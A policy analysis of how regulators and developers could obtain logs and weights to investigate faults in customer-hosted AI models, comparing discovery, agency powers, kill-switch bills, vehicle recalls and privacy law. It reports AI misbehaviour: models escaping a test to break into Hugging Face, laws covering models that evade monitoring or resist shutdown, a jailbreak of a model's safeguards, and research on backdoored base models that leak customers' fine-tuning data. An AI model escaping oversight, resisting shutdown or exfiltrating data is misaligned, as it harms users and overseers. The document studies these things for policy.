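| 9 July 2026 | News outlets ask the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence |

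The May order made OpenAI "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". That included chats users had deleted themselves, which normally disappear within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order affected people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and companies using the ordinary API. Enterprise and education customers were exempt. Companies with zero-retention agreements were unaffected because OpenAI had stored nothing for the order to preserve. The order would not have reached a company running an open-weight OpenAI model on its own servers either, since OpenAI would have had no logs from it.

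The parties agreed to end the arrangement in October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep saving new logs for accounts linked to websites the publishers had named. The order had narrowed from nearly all users to a few accounts in less than five months.

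The publishers also reduced their demands. They first asked for 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. They later asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes these as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded all business, education and API customers. OpenAI held tens of billions of logs, so the sample was at most about one in a thousand.

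In October 2025 OpenAI changed its mind and proposed to search the sample by keyword and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang refused. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains that she thought the other conversations also mattered, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers generally compete with journalism. Stein agreed. He accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but thought the small sample, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order were sufficient safeguards. He also noted that users had chosen to give OpenAI their words, unlike people whose phones are tapped.

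A developer suing the bank could point to Wang's ruling. The bank might well offer only the conversations that mention the bad product, but to find out what triggers the steering, the developer also needs conversations in which the model behaved properly. The precedent isn't strong, though, because Stein asked only whether Wang had made a clear mistake. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that her rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Another judge could lawfully decide the other way. Savers' conversations are also harder to anonymise than most, since a client's age, debts and pension may identify them without a name.

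Random samples suit common faults better than rare ones. If the bank's model steers clients in one conversation in a hundred, a random 20,000 of its million yearly conversations would contain about 200 cases. If it steers them in one in 100,000, there would be only ten cases a year, and the same 2% sample would have an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of missing them all. To find a fault that rare, the developer would need the bank to search every conversation.

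That means relying on the bank's account of what its search can do. Reliance of this kind became the most bitterly disputed part of the OpenAI case. The March order covered 78 million logs in one store and 10 million in another. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs predated a filter OpenAI added to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, so they recorded how the system behaved before the repair. Wang also found that the employee OpenAI had chosen to testify about its systems "was not sufficiently or properly prepared", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows these cases.

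In July the news outlets alleged that OpenAI had for two years misdescribed its ability to search its training data and logs. The Daily News's lawyer said the company had hidden and destroyed evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). OpenAI maintains that it complied with the order for 20 million logs, and it has accused the Times of deleting evidence of its own. In November the case was still awaiting a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

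Courts can compel the production of enormous numbers of AI conversations, even over serious privacy objections. About eight months passed between the first demand and Stein's decision on a sample that OpenAI itself had suggested. That delay is tolerable for a copyright claim about past conduct, but not for a fault in a model that is still advising savers.

### What agencies can demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand information without filing a lawsuit. It can send a civil investigative demand, an order to produce documents, answer written questions or testify, to anyone it believes has relevant material, including a company it doesn't suspect of wrongdoing. The recipient has up to 20 days to ask the Commission to change or withdraw the demand. If the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to a federal court to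 enforce it.

If a retailer ran a customer-held model that gave shoppers false information about refunds, the FTC could demand the logs from the retailer and the training records from the developer. Congress exempted banks from the FTC's main consumer-protection power, but the FTC could perhaps still seek records from a bank as a witness in an investigation of the developer. The Right to Financial Privacy Act, however, generally entitles a bank's individual clients to notice and a chance to object before a federal agency gets their financial records.

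The developer would be unlikely to see the results. The FTC can share documents it obtains through such a demand only with Congress, law enforcement agencies and a few others, unless whoever produced the documents consents.

The bank's own regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), has much more power. It supervises national banks and may examine all of a bank's affairs without suspecting wrongdoing or getting a judge's approval. The clients' right to notice doesn't apply to ordinary supervision. OCC examiners could read the logs, question the staff who fine-tuned the model and watch them rerun the bad conversations. They could probably examine the weights too, though few would know how to analyze them. Under the Bank Service Company Act, the OCC can also examine certain services that outside companies perform for a bank. That might cover a developer that hosted the model,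 but it applies less clearly to one that only licensed the model to a bank that runs it alone.

The OCC treats its examination findings as its own confidential property. The bank may not pass them on without permission, even if it now wants the developer's help. It can generally still share its logs, which it kept for its own purposes.

The OCC can also order a bank to stop an unsafe practice and correct it. Such orders often require the bank to hire an independent consultant. The OCC could therefore require the bank to find out why its model steers clients and to show that the repair works, while letting the bank choose whom to ask for help. If the fault was in the base model, the bank would soon need the developer's help. Of all the American powers over the bank, this indirect pressure seems most likely to get the bank to listen to the developer, but the OCC would have to think the matter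 warranted an order.

### State laws that apply to developers

California and New York have passed the best-known American laws on the most capable AI models. Neither law requires a customer to give anyone access to its systems.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example took 6.3 × 10²⁴, about a sixteenth of that, so the law wouldn't cover it. If the bank had licensed a model above the threshold, the law's duties would fall on whoever trained it, because the bank's fine-tuning uses far less computing power.

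A developer of such a model must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Bad savings advice does not meet the definition, which covers four situations: someone steals, alters or gains access to the weights and a person dies or is hurt; a catastrophic risk comes about; the developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is hurt; or a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

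New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises state-chartered banks. If the department learned of a base-model fault from a developer's report, it could use its older supervisory powers to examine a bank running the same model, a potentially useful side effect of where the legislature put the office.

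In both states the deadline depends on the developer finding out. If the model runs on an air-gapped network, the developer may not know there is anything to report. California's emergency office also accepts reports from the public, so a customer's employee could file one, though no one is required to.

Congress may override these laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in incident reporting, outside audits and risk disclosure. One of its sponsors has since published an outline that would keep the more protective state laws, but no revised text had appeared by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

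### Proposals to shut models down

The two most discussed federal proposals are about stopping a dangerous model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the House on 23 July 2026. It was in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, just elected chair of the House Democratic Caucus, wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January. If it hasn't passed by then, a member would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

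Anthropic has shown lawmakers a rival draft bill, but nobody has introduced it. Its contents are known from a leak to Politico, summarised in *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened: unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage; interference with a shutdown; hiding from a monitor; or "loss of control" | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls |
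| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What the order can do | Slow, restrict or shut down the model | Suspend the model's release or use |
| Who inspects | Homeland Security, to check that a company has obeyed an order | Registered evaluators, who assess developers periodically |

The Kill Switch Act would cover only companies that operate an AI model, or a system containing one, and offer the technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. The company must have earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous year, and the model must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. A covered company would have to be able to stop the model and cut off users, and it would have to report incidents within 15 days. Breaking these rules could cost up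 to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day.

The bank might meet the first two tests, since it offers savers an adviser built on the model, but it wouldn't earn $500 million from it. So the bank isn't covered, but the model's developer probably is if it also runs a large hosted service. Must that developer be able to switch off the bank's copy?

The bill requires a company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", but doesn't specify whether that means every copy of the model or only the copies the company itself operates. If it means every copy, the bill would effectively ban selling a model without a way to stop it remotely. Google's connected server, with its heartbeat, might comply, but its air-gapped version would not. If it means only the copies the company operates, the requirement wouldn't cover the bank's copy. Homeland Security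 might decide which reading applies, because when it updates the definitions each year, it must consider how developers make weights available.

A developer that only publishes open weights offers no interface or hosted service, so it appears to fall outside the "AI Kill Switch" bill, and it couldn't comply anyway. The bill fits closed-weight models best, and Lieu has argued for it by pointing to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

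Some of the bill's smaller provisions would help an investigator more than the switch would. A company that receives an emergency order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry and, as far as it can, notify its operators and users, so the bank should at least learn that something was wrong. The on-site inspections are only for checking that the company carried out the order, but a separate clause lets Homeland Security conduct investigations and subpoena testimony and documents. That clause isn't limited to covered companies, so the department could arguably subpoena the bank's logs. The daily fines apply only to covered companies, so the department would probably need a court to enforce the subpoena. The bill doesn't give the developer access to what the department collects.

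It is even less clear whether Anthropic's draft would apply to customers. A judge could suspend a model's "use", which might include use by people who hold their own copies, but the reports describe evaluators examining developers and don't mention anyone examining a customer. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, but it would have assessed the model the developer released, not the bank's modified version.

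### How fast a hosted model can disappear

The government can get a hosted model withdrawn without a kill-switch law, as it showed in June 2026 when the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the controls followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find security weaknesses and demonstrate how to exploit them.

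The order restricted access only for foreign nationals. But Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Customers on Amazon's Bedrock lost Fable 5 three days after first getting it. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored both models.

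Such an episode could not happen in the same way to a bank with the weights on its own server. The bank might have had a legal duty to keep foreign nationals away from the model, but Anthropic could not have cut off its access, and the government would not have known immediately whether the bank had complied. The bank might also have complied more precisely, because it knows who its employees are and has checked its clients' identities. It could have blocked the people the order named and kept the service running for everyone else.

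The order stopped people from using the models while the government and Anthropic dealt with a weakness that someone else had already found. It did not give anyone access to customers' records.

### Should an agency have emergency powers?

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act argue that under current law, shutting down a model depends on the developer's preparations and goodwill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that "no law guarantees" that the companies building the most powerful models can turn them off when they malfunction. The discovery timetable partly supports him, because a reply to a document request in September would come too late if a model were attacking other companies' computers. A graduated power, which lets the government slow a model or disable one of its abilities before shutting it down completely,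 also seems more usable than a power that only allows a complete shutdown.

The trigger is the weakest part of the bill. Ten deaths and $100 million in damage are clear thresholds. The bank's adviser would fall well below them if its steering cost each of 10,000 clients $2,000, a total of $20 million. But "loss of control" has no minimum harm. It means that a model pursues, outside a test, a goal its developer or operator did not intend. That arguably covers a model that keeps promoting a product nobody told it to promote, or one that pads its answers because training rewarded length. Homeland Security's orders must be proportionate, which should prevent absurd results, but a determined official would still have wide discretion. The D.C. Circuit read "manipulate" broadly in the Pentagon case, so developers have some reason to worry about loosely drafted powers.

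The same definitions may also not cover the event that prompted the bill. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The bill excludes incidents in structured testing and systems a company hasn't offered to others. The attack began inside a structured test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. One could argue that the test ended when the agent escaped, but OpenAI would still have a reasonable case for exemption.

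Court review comes late. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Defying the order for the first week could cost $140 million, so almost any company would comply first and sue afterwards. If the order was a mistake, the hospitals and banks that relied on the model would already have been harmed. The bill requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, and to consider letting operators fall back on an earlier version, but it doesn't require either in an emergency.

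Anthropic's draft requires a judge's approval first, which protects companies better against a hostile or careless official. But its thresholds are very high. An AI system that had killed 20 people and was likely to kill 20 more would not meet them, and critics quoted by Tech Times UK accuse the company of letting AI firms set the acceptable number of deaths. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in making its own products hard to suspend. Its choice of a court is easier to defend than its thresholds, because judges can act within hours if necessary. A law could let Homeland Security issue a short emergency order at once, but require it to persuade a judge within a few days to extend the order. That would address most of the objection to court review with little loss of speed.

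A shutdown may not be the most useful order for finding the cause of a fault, because turning off a server wipes its working memory. The Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve "weights and telemetry" also doesn't clearly cover the settings, the document store or the conversations. An order to copy and keep all of these would burden a customer very little and interrupt nothing, so the law could set a much lower threshold for it than for an order to stop. Neither proposal would let an agency send the bank such an order.

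## How far does vehicle recall law carry over?

Since 1966, American vehicle recall law has dealt with dangerous products that customers already own and may not want to give up, even for a day. It gives a regulator strong powers over carmakers and crashed cars, but relies mainly on the offer of a free repair to get other owners to bring in their cars.

### How a recall works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, oversees vehicle recalls. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a carmaker that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must tell NHTSA and the cars' owners. If the maker does nothing, NHTSA can test and inspect vehicles itself. If it initially decides that there is a defect, it must publish that decision and give the maker the information behind it. The maker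 can then dispute the defect or its effect on safety. If NHTSA still finds a safety defect, it must order the maker to notify owners and remedy the defect.

Carmakers start most recalls without such pressure. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) lists 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, of which the agency influenced 102. But those 102 covered 14.8 million vehicles, about half the vehicles recalled that year.

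NHTSA can prove a defect without finding its cause. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), wheels had broken on some pickup trucks, often after owners overloaded the trucks with camper bodies. The D.C. Circuit held that a significant number of failures was enough to prove a defect, even if nobody had identified an engineering fault. It also held that GM had to answer for misuse it could reasonably have foreseen. A similar test would suit AI models, because developers often can't explain a fault even when they have all the records, as OpenAI found after a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users.

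The maker's notice must describe the defect and the risk, and explain how to get a free remedy. The maker chooses whether to repair the car, replace it, or refund the price less depreciation. Under the U.S. Code, cars first sold more than 15 years before the notice do not qualify for a free remedy. A vehicle recall usually leaves the owner with the same car, whereas a recall under the AI Act returns a system to its provider or takes it out of use.

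NHTSA also has broad powers to collect evidence. Under the U.S. Code, its officers may copy any record related to the vehicle safety law and enter places where companies make cars or hold them for sale. After an accident, they may enter the premises where the car is, inspect it and impound it for up to 72 hours. If this makes the car unusable for a time or less valuable, NHTSA must pay the owner reasonable compensation. The agency can also order "any person" to answer questions under oath and ask a court to enforce the order.

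An equivalent power over AI models would work quite well at the bank. Officials could probably copy the fine-tuned weights, settings and logs in much less than 72 hours, and the bank could claim compensation if it had to suspend its adviser while they did.

NHTSA's early-warning system would be less useful. It requires carmakers to send the agency data on injury claims and other signs of possible defects, but the agency can't use it to demand information that a carmaker doesn't have. A developer without telemetry would have very little to send.

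### Why many recalled cars stay unrepaired

The maker's duty to repair a recalled car begins when somebody presents it for repair. Federal law doesn't require private owners to do that, and many never do. By NHTSA's count, the average completion rate was 73.4% for vehicle recalls begun in 2024, 67.0% for those begun in 2023 and 61.5% for those begun in 2021. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* notes that recalls don't expire, so these rates may still rise.

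Recall completion rates for tyres, child seats and other equipment were lower than for vehicles in every year from 2021 to 2024. NHTSA's main explanation is that states register vehicles, so a carmaker can find out who owns them. Nobody keeps such a register for AI models, so a model recall might do no better than a child-seat recall.

Rental companies face a stricter law, named after Raechel and Jacqueline Houck, two sisters who died in 2004 in a rented car with an unrepaired defect. A rental company must stop renting out a recalled car within 24 hours of getting the notice, or within 48 hours if the notice covers more than 5,000 of its vehicles. Until a repair is available, the company may rent the car out only if the notice describes a temporary fix that removes the danger and the company has made that fix.

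The bank is more like a rental company than a private driver, because its clients bear the risk. A rule like the one for rental companies would require the bank to take the AI adviser offline within a day of hearing from the developer. That would protect clients, but only once the developer knew there was a fault, and the bank would still not have to share its logs.

A rule like this also needs to define carefully who it covers. The rental law generally doesn't apply to drivers who carry passengers in their own cars. More than one in four taxis and rideshare vehicles in 16 large American cities had at least one unfixed recall, according to Claims Journal's *1 in 4 Taxis, Rideshare Vehicles Have Unfixed Recalls* (2026).

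Governments can force private owners to cooperate. After Volkswagen's diesel-emissions scandal, German authorities banned some cars from the road because their owners had refused the required software update.

### Remote repairs and crash reports

An owner's reluctance matters much less when the manufacturer can update the vehicle remotely. In spring 2026, the rearview camera in some Teslas could stay blank for up to 11 seconds after the driver shifted into reverse. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed* says the company began sending out corrected software on 11 April. The recall covered 218,868 American vehicles, according to the Miami Herald's *Tesla rare mistake prompts it to recall thousands of U.S. vehicles*. TFLcar's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 219,000 Cars for Delayed Rearview Camera Images* (2026) reports that 99.92% of them had the update by the time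 Tesla filed its notice with NHTSA in May, so about 175 cars still lacked it.

Repairs by remote update are now common. In 2025, carmakers recalled about 4.4 million vehicles that they could repair at least partly this way. In February 2026, Ford (2026) announced a single recall of 4,380,609 vehicles to correct software that controls trailers. Owners can accept the update remotely or have a technician install it.

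But an update can reach every vehicle without fixing the fault. Waymo's driverless taxis had been driving past stopped school buses. The company finished sending out corrected software on 17 November 2025 and then filed a formal recall. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) gives the number of recalled vehicles as 3,067. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

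A developer that sent the bank a corrected base model could face the same problem. It would know that the bank had installed the new version, but would need fresh conversations to find out whether the steering had stopped.

NHTSA gets some of its evidence about automated vehicles through a standing order, first issued in 2021 under its power to question "any person". As amended in June 2025, the order requires the companies it names to report serious crashes, including those in which someone died or went to hospital, within five days of learning about them. It covers crashes in which the automated system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies report less serious crashes of driverless vehicles monthly.

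The order covers operators as well as makers, which is its most useful feature for AI. A similar order could require both the bank and the developer to report, so the regulator would hear about a fault even if the developer did not know about it. A report would not necessarily include the bank's logs, but it would give the regulator a reason to ask for them.

We can learn little from robotaxi recalls about customers who refuse access, because the company that develops the driving software usually runs the cars too. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes and others failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California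 bans robotaxis from freeways*). Waymo could examine its own logs without asking anyone, like a developer running a model on its own service.

### Who may read a car's crash recorder

The closest legal parallel to the logs on a customer's server is the data in a car's event data recorder, which stores details such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. State courts disagree about whether police conduct a "search" under the Fourth Amendment when they download this data (Harper, 2020, *Automobile Data Recorders and the Future of the Fourth Amendment*).

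The Driver Privacy Act of 2015, printed in the notes to the U.S. Code, makes the data the property of the car's owner, or of the lessee if the car is leased. Nobody else may access it unless one of five exceptions applies.

| Exception | What it allows | A similar rule for the bank's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Court or agency order | A court or agency with jurisdiction may authorise access, subject to its rules of evidence | The developer would need a case in which to ask |
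| Consent | The owner or lessee may agree in writing, electronically or on a recording, or by accepting a subscription that describes how the data will be used | The bank could consent in its licence, before any fault appeared |
| Official safety investigation | NHTSA or the National Transportation Safety Board may retrieve the data if they don't disclose the owner's identity | A regulator could read the logs without the bank's consent |
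| Emergency medical response | Rescuers may use the data to decide whether a crash needs medical help, or to provide it | Nothing very similar |
| Traffic safety research | Researchers may use the data if they don't disclose the owner's identity | Researchers could compare anonymised logs from many banks |

The Act gives the carmaker no special right to read the recorder, but official investigators seem to be expected to share their findings with the carmaker. They may not normally disclose the vehicle identification number with the data, but they may disclose it to the manufacturer that certified the car. A regulator with the same permission could send the bank's developer the relevant excerpts, without clients' names, and tell it which version of the model produced them. The AI Act gives the developer no route to a customer's evidence as clear as this.

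The parallel is weakest on privacy. A crash recorder stores a few seconds of measurements, although in December 2024 NHTSA extended the required pre-crash recording in future cars from five seconds to 20. The bank's logs contain whole conversations about clients' savings, debts and families. The person who owns a car is often the one driving it, so giving the owner control usually protects the person the data describes. Giving the bank control of its logs would protect the bank's secrets, but its clients would have no say. An AI version of the Act would need to protect them separately.

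Federal rules also require carmakers to make sure a tool for reading the recorder is commercially available. This requirement would be worth copying for sealed AI servers, because permission to read a log is useless if neither the bank nor an investigator can extract it.

### Where a model differs from a car

The table compares cars with customer-held models on the points that matter most to a recall.

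| | Cars | Customer-held models | Could a law close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable units | Each car has its own number | Unmodified copies are identical | Yes, for licensed copies |
| Register of owners | States keep one | Nobody keeps one | For businesses, but not for every download |
| Stable product | Most parts stay the same for years | Documents and settings may change daily | Partly, if customers must keep old versions |
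| Owner modification | Usually limited | Fine-tuning can cause the fault | No, but it could divide responsibility |
| Remote repair | Works for many software faults | Works for connected copies, but customers must redo their fine-tuning | Not across an air gap |
| Regulator with laboratories | NHTSA has a test centre in Ohio | Government institutes test models but can't order a recall | Yes, with money and new powers |

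Several of these differences exist only because nobody has legislated for models yet. Cars had no standard identification number until the 17-character federal format arrived with the 1981 model year. A law could require developers to number each commercial licence and register the customer's name, and require the customer to add a hash of its fine-tuned model to the register. The administrative cost would be small for a bank but might burden a small business.

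Repairing a model on an air-gapped network would resemble an old-fashioned recall, except that a technician would visit the customer instead of the customer visiting a dealer. The developer would still have to trust the customer to install the new version.

The analogy with vehicle recalls fails for models that anyone can download. NHTSA can calculate a recall's completion rate, the share of recalled cars that have been repaired, because the carmaker knows how many it built. Nobody can count the copies of an open-weight model, so nobody could calculate that rate for one.

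Fine-tuning also weakens the analogy. If one car's brakes fail, the maker can usually test another car of the same model. The developer of the bank's model can't do this, because the bank has the only copy of the fine-tuned model. Repair is also harder, because if the base model is at fault, the developer can supply a better one, but the bank will have to fine-tune and test it again. If the bank's client records caused the steering, a new base model may learn the same behavior from them.

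The GM case offers a sensible way to divide responsibility. Developers know that customers will fine-tune their models, and many encourage it. A developer should therefore be responsible if a model becomes dangerous after ordinary fine-tuning, but not if a bank trained its adviser on years of biased sales advice. Investigators would need evidence from the bank to determine which had happened.

If Congress applied a copy of the vehicle statute to AI models, savers could complain to the new regulator in June, and the regulator could order the bank to answer questions and produce its logs. If the regulator found that the model was steering clients and made an initial decision that the base model was defective, it would have to give the developer the information behind that decision, except perhaps for trade secrets, which a separate section protects. The developer would then see much of what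 it had asked for. But if the regulator blamed the bank's fine-tuning from the start, it would have to give that information to the bank, as the maker of the altered model, and the developer might see only the public notice.

### What aviation and medicine would add

Air-accident investigation gives manufacturers a much more direct role. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, takes control of the evidence, including the flight recorders from an airline's aircraft. It can invite the aircraft's manufacturer, the airline and others with useful expertise to join the investigation as "parties". Their engineers help examine the evidence, but the board alone decides the probable cause. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers' representatives, and may not publish what they learn without permission. Courts can't admit the board's report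 as evidence in a claim for damages.

A public board would give the developer of the bank's model more access than any recall law could. The board would take the logs and a copy of the fine-tuned model, and the developer's engineers would study them alongside the bank's staff. The bank would have less reason to fear that the developer was preparing a lawsuit or looking for unpaid licence fees.

The board also needs the manufacturer's knowledge. After a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, NTSB investigators had to rely on Tesla to decode the car's data. But the arrangement gives a company under suspicion a part in the investigation, so the board must be willing to discipline it. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from another investigation for releasing information before the board had checked it. (Tesla said it had withdrawn.)

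Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board on this model in 2016. The US government later set up a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022. It brought officials and company experts together to study major incidents, but could not compel anyone to provide evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. A board for AI would need subpoena power to get evidence from a reluctant bank. It would also have to select its cases, and might not take one about poor savings advice.

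Medical-device law requires the customer to report suspected harm. If a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, an American hospital must tell both the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer within the same period, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who made the device. The manufacturer must then investigate and seek further information from the hospital, but these rules don't require the hospital to hand over the device.

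Under a similar rule that also covered serious financial harm, a bank that discovered the steering on Monday 1 June would have to report it to the developer by 15 June. The developer would learn what had happened and roughly when, which would help it decide what to test, but it would still have to ask for the logs and the weights.

Health privacy law allows a hospital to give a manufacturer patient information without the patient's consent for safety work on a device the FDA regulates. The hospital therefore cannot refuse that kind of request on the ground that privacy law forbids it. Lawmakers could give banks a similarly narrow permission to share client records with a model's developer. A bank could still refuse to help, but it could no longer argue that confidentiality law required it to.

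*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on healthcare, transport and cybersecurity to propose combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public. Voluntary reports and reports from the public matter because organisations don't always report their own problems, even when the law requires it. In 2016, the FDA announced that some of the 17 hospitals it had inspected after a series of device scandals had failed to report deaths or serious injuries.

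## How can an investigation protect the customer's secrets?

An organisation may keep quiet about a fault to hide it or to protect secrets, including other people's. The bank's logs contain details of clients' savings and debts, and probably of their illnesses and divorces, because people tell financial advisers about these. If the bank's lawyers have used the model, the logs may also contain legal advice. In American courts, a company that voluntarily shows such advice to an outsider usually loses the right to keep it out of a lawsuit.

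The logs may also contain passwords, and an attacker could learn from the record of a successful prompt injection how to repeat it. The fine-tuning reflects how the bank sells its products, which the law protects as a trade secret only while the bank takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Even a friendly developer would therefore have to sign a confidentiality agreement before getting access.

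### What a fine-tuned model can give away

Sharing a copy of the weights instead of the logs can still expose the customer's secrets, because a fine-tuned model can repeat parts of its training data. An outsider may be able to make it do so without the weights.

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, tested this on four language models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Each model came in five versions, fine-tuned on invented documents about different subjects, such as a drug approval or Roman concrete. The documents contained specific false facts, and the team tried to recover them without being told the subject. They gave each model an almost empty opening, such as "The" or "It", and let it continue. At every step they compared the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and its base model gave to each possible next word:

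score = (1 + β) × log(p_fine-tuned) − β × log(p_base)

With β set to 1, as in the main experiment, the formula favours words that fine-tuning made more likely. Suppose the bank's model gives the name of its savings product a probability of 0.02 and the word "first" a probability of 0.03, while the base model gives them 0.001 and 0.03. The bank's model would normally produce "first" more often, but the formula gives the product's name about 13 times as much weight.

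In 16 of the 20 cases, the method recovered at least two specific facts, such as exact names and numbers. A rival method that needs the weights usually recovered only the general subject. The models also kept mentioning Dr. Elena Rodriguez, an invented expert who often appeared in the AI-written training documents, although nobody had meant to teach the models about her. A bank can therefore expect its model to reveal details that the bank never meant to teach it.

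Those documents repeated their facts many times, though, and a bank's records may mention each client only once or twice. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) found more mixed results with 26,306 real hospital discharge summaries. The researchers showed a model the text just before a patient's name, plus the name's first letter. A 1-billion-weight model completed names correctly 91 times after fine-tuning and 25 times before, but it produced only 15 different names in either case. For an 8-billion-weight model, the number of correct completions fell from 83 before fine-tuning to 48 after. Szep and colleagues treat such tests as giving a rough minimum for memorisation, but *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an argument that they overstate it when the prompt hints at the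 answer.

The weights can also reveal business information without naming anyone. *WARP* (2026) uses a model's weights to estimate how much of its fine-tuning data came from each source. Its average error was about 5 percentage points on one small, older model and about 10 on another. If the method worked on the bank's model, a competitor might learn how much of the bank's advice concerned mortgages and how much concerned pensions.

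A dishonest developer could extract a customer's data far more effectively than any of these methods. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*. Before releasing a base model, they trained it to respond to a special instruction by repeating questions from its training data that began with a given word. They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 new examples, as a customer would, and gave it the instruction. The model had learned to repeat whatever it was last trained on, so it revealed the customer's data. In one realistic test, the team recovered 76.3% of the customer's questions word for word. When they knew the opening words in advance, they recovered up to 94.9%.

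The researchers needed only to ask the model questions. None of the several defences they tried worked well without making the model noticeably worse. One of the two customer datasets contained financial questions, and one of the researchers works at MYbank, a Chinese online bank. The attack depends on a common default setting, under which fine-tuning trains the model to predict the customers' questions as well as the answers. A bank could probably reduce the risk by changing that setting, although Szep and colleagues found that models can memorise names that appear only in the questions.

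### What privacy law asks before the bank shares anything

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main privacy law, covers the bank's logs because they concern identifiable people (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016).

The bank first needs a legal basis for sharing logs that contain its clients' data. Consent is impractical, because the bank would have to ask every client and any of them could later withdraw it. A legal duty to share would be enough, but the AI Act doesn't create one. That leaves "legitimate interests", which may be the bank's own or those of a third party, such as the developer. The bank has to weigh these interests against its clients' rights, and the sharing must be necessary. It isn't necessary if the bank can find the cause by running tests itself. If a developer starts by demanding everything, the demand will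 probably fail on necessity alone.

The bank collected the conversations to advise savers, and without consent or a specific law it may reuse them only for a compatible purpose. Finding out why the adviser gave bad advice is close to the original purpose, but training the developer's next model isn't. The bank must also send no more than the investigation needs, which might mean 50 bad conversations and some normal ones for comparison.

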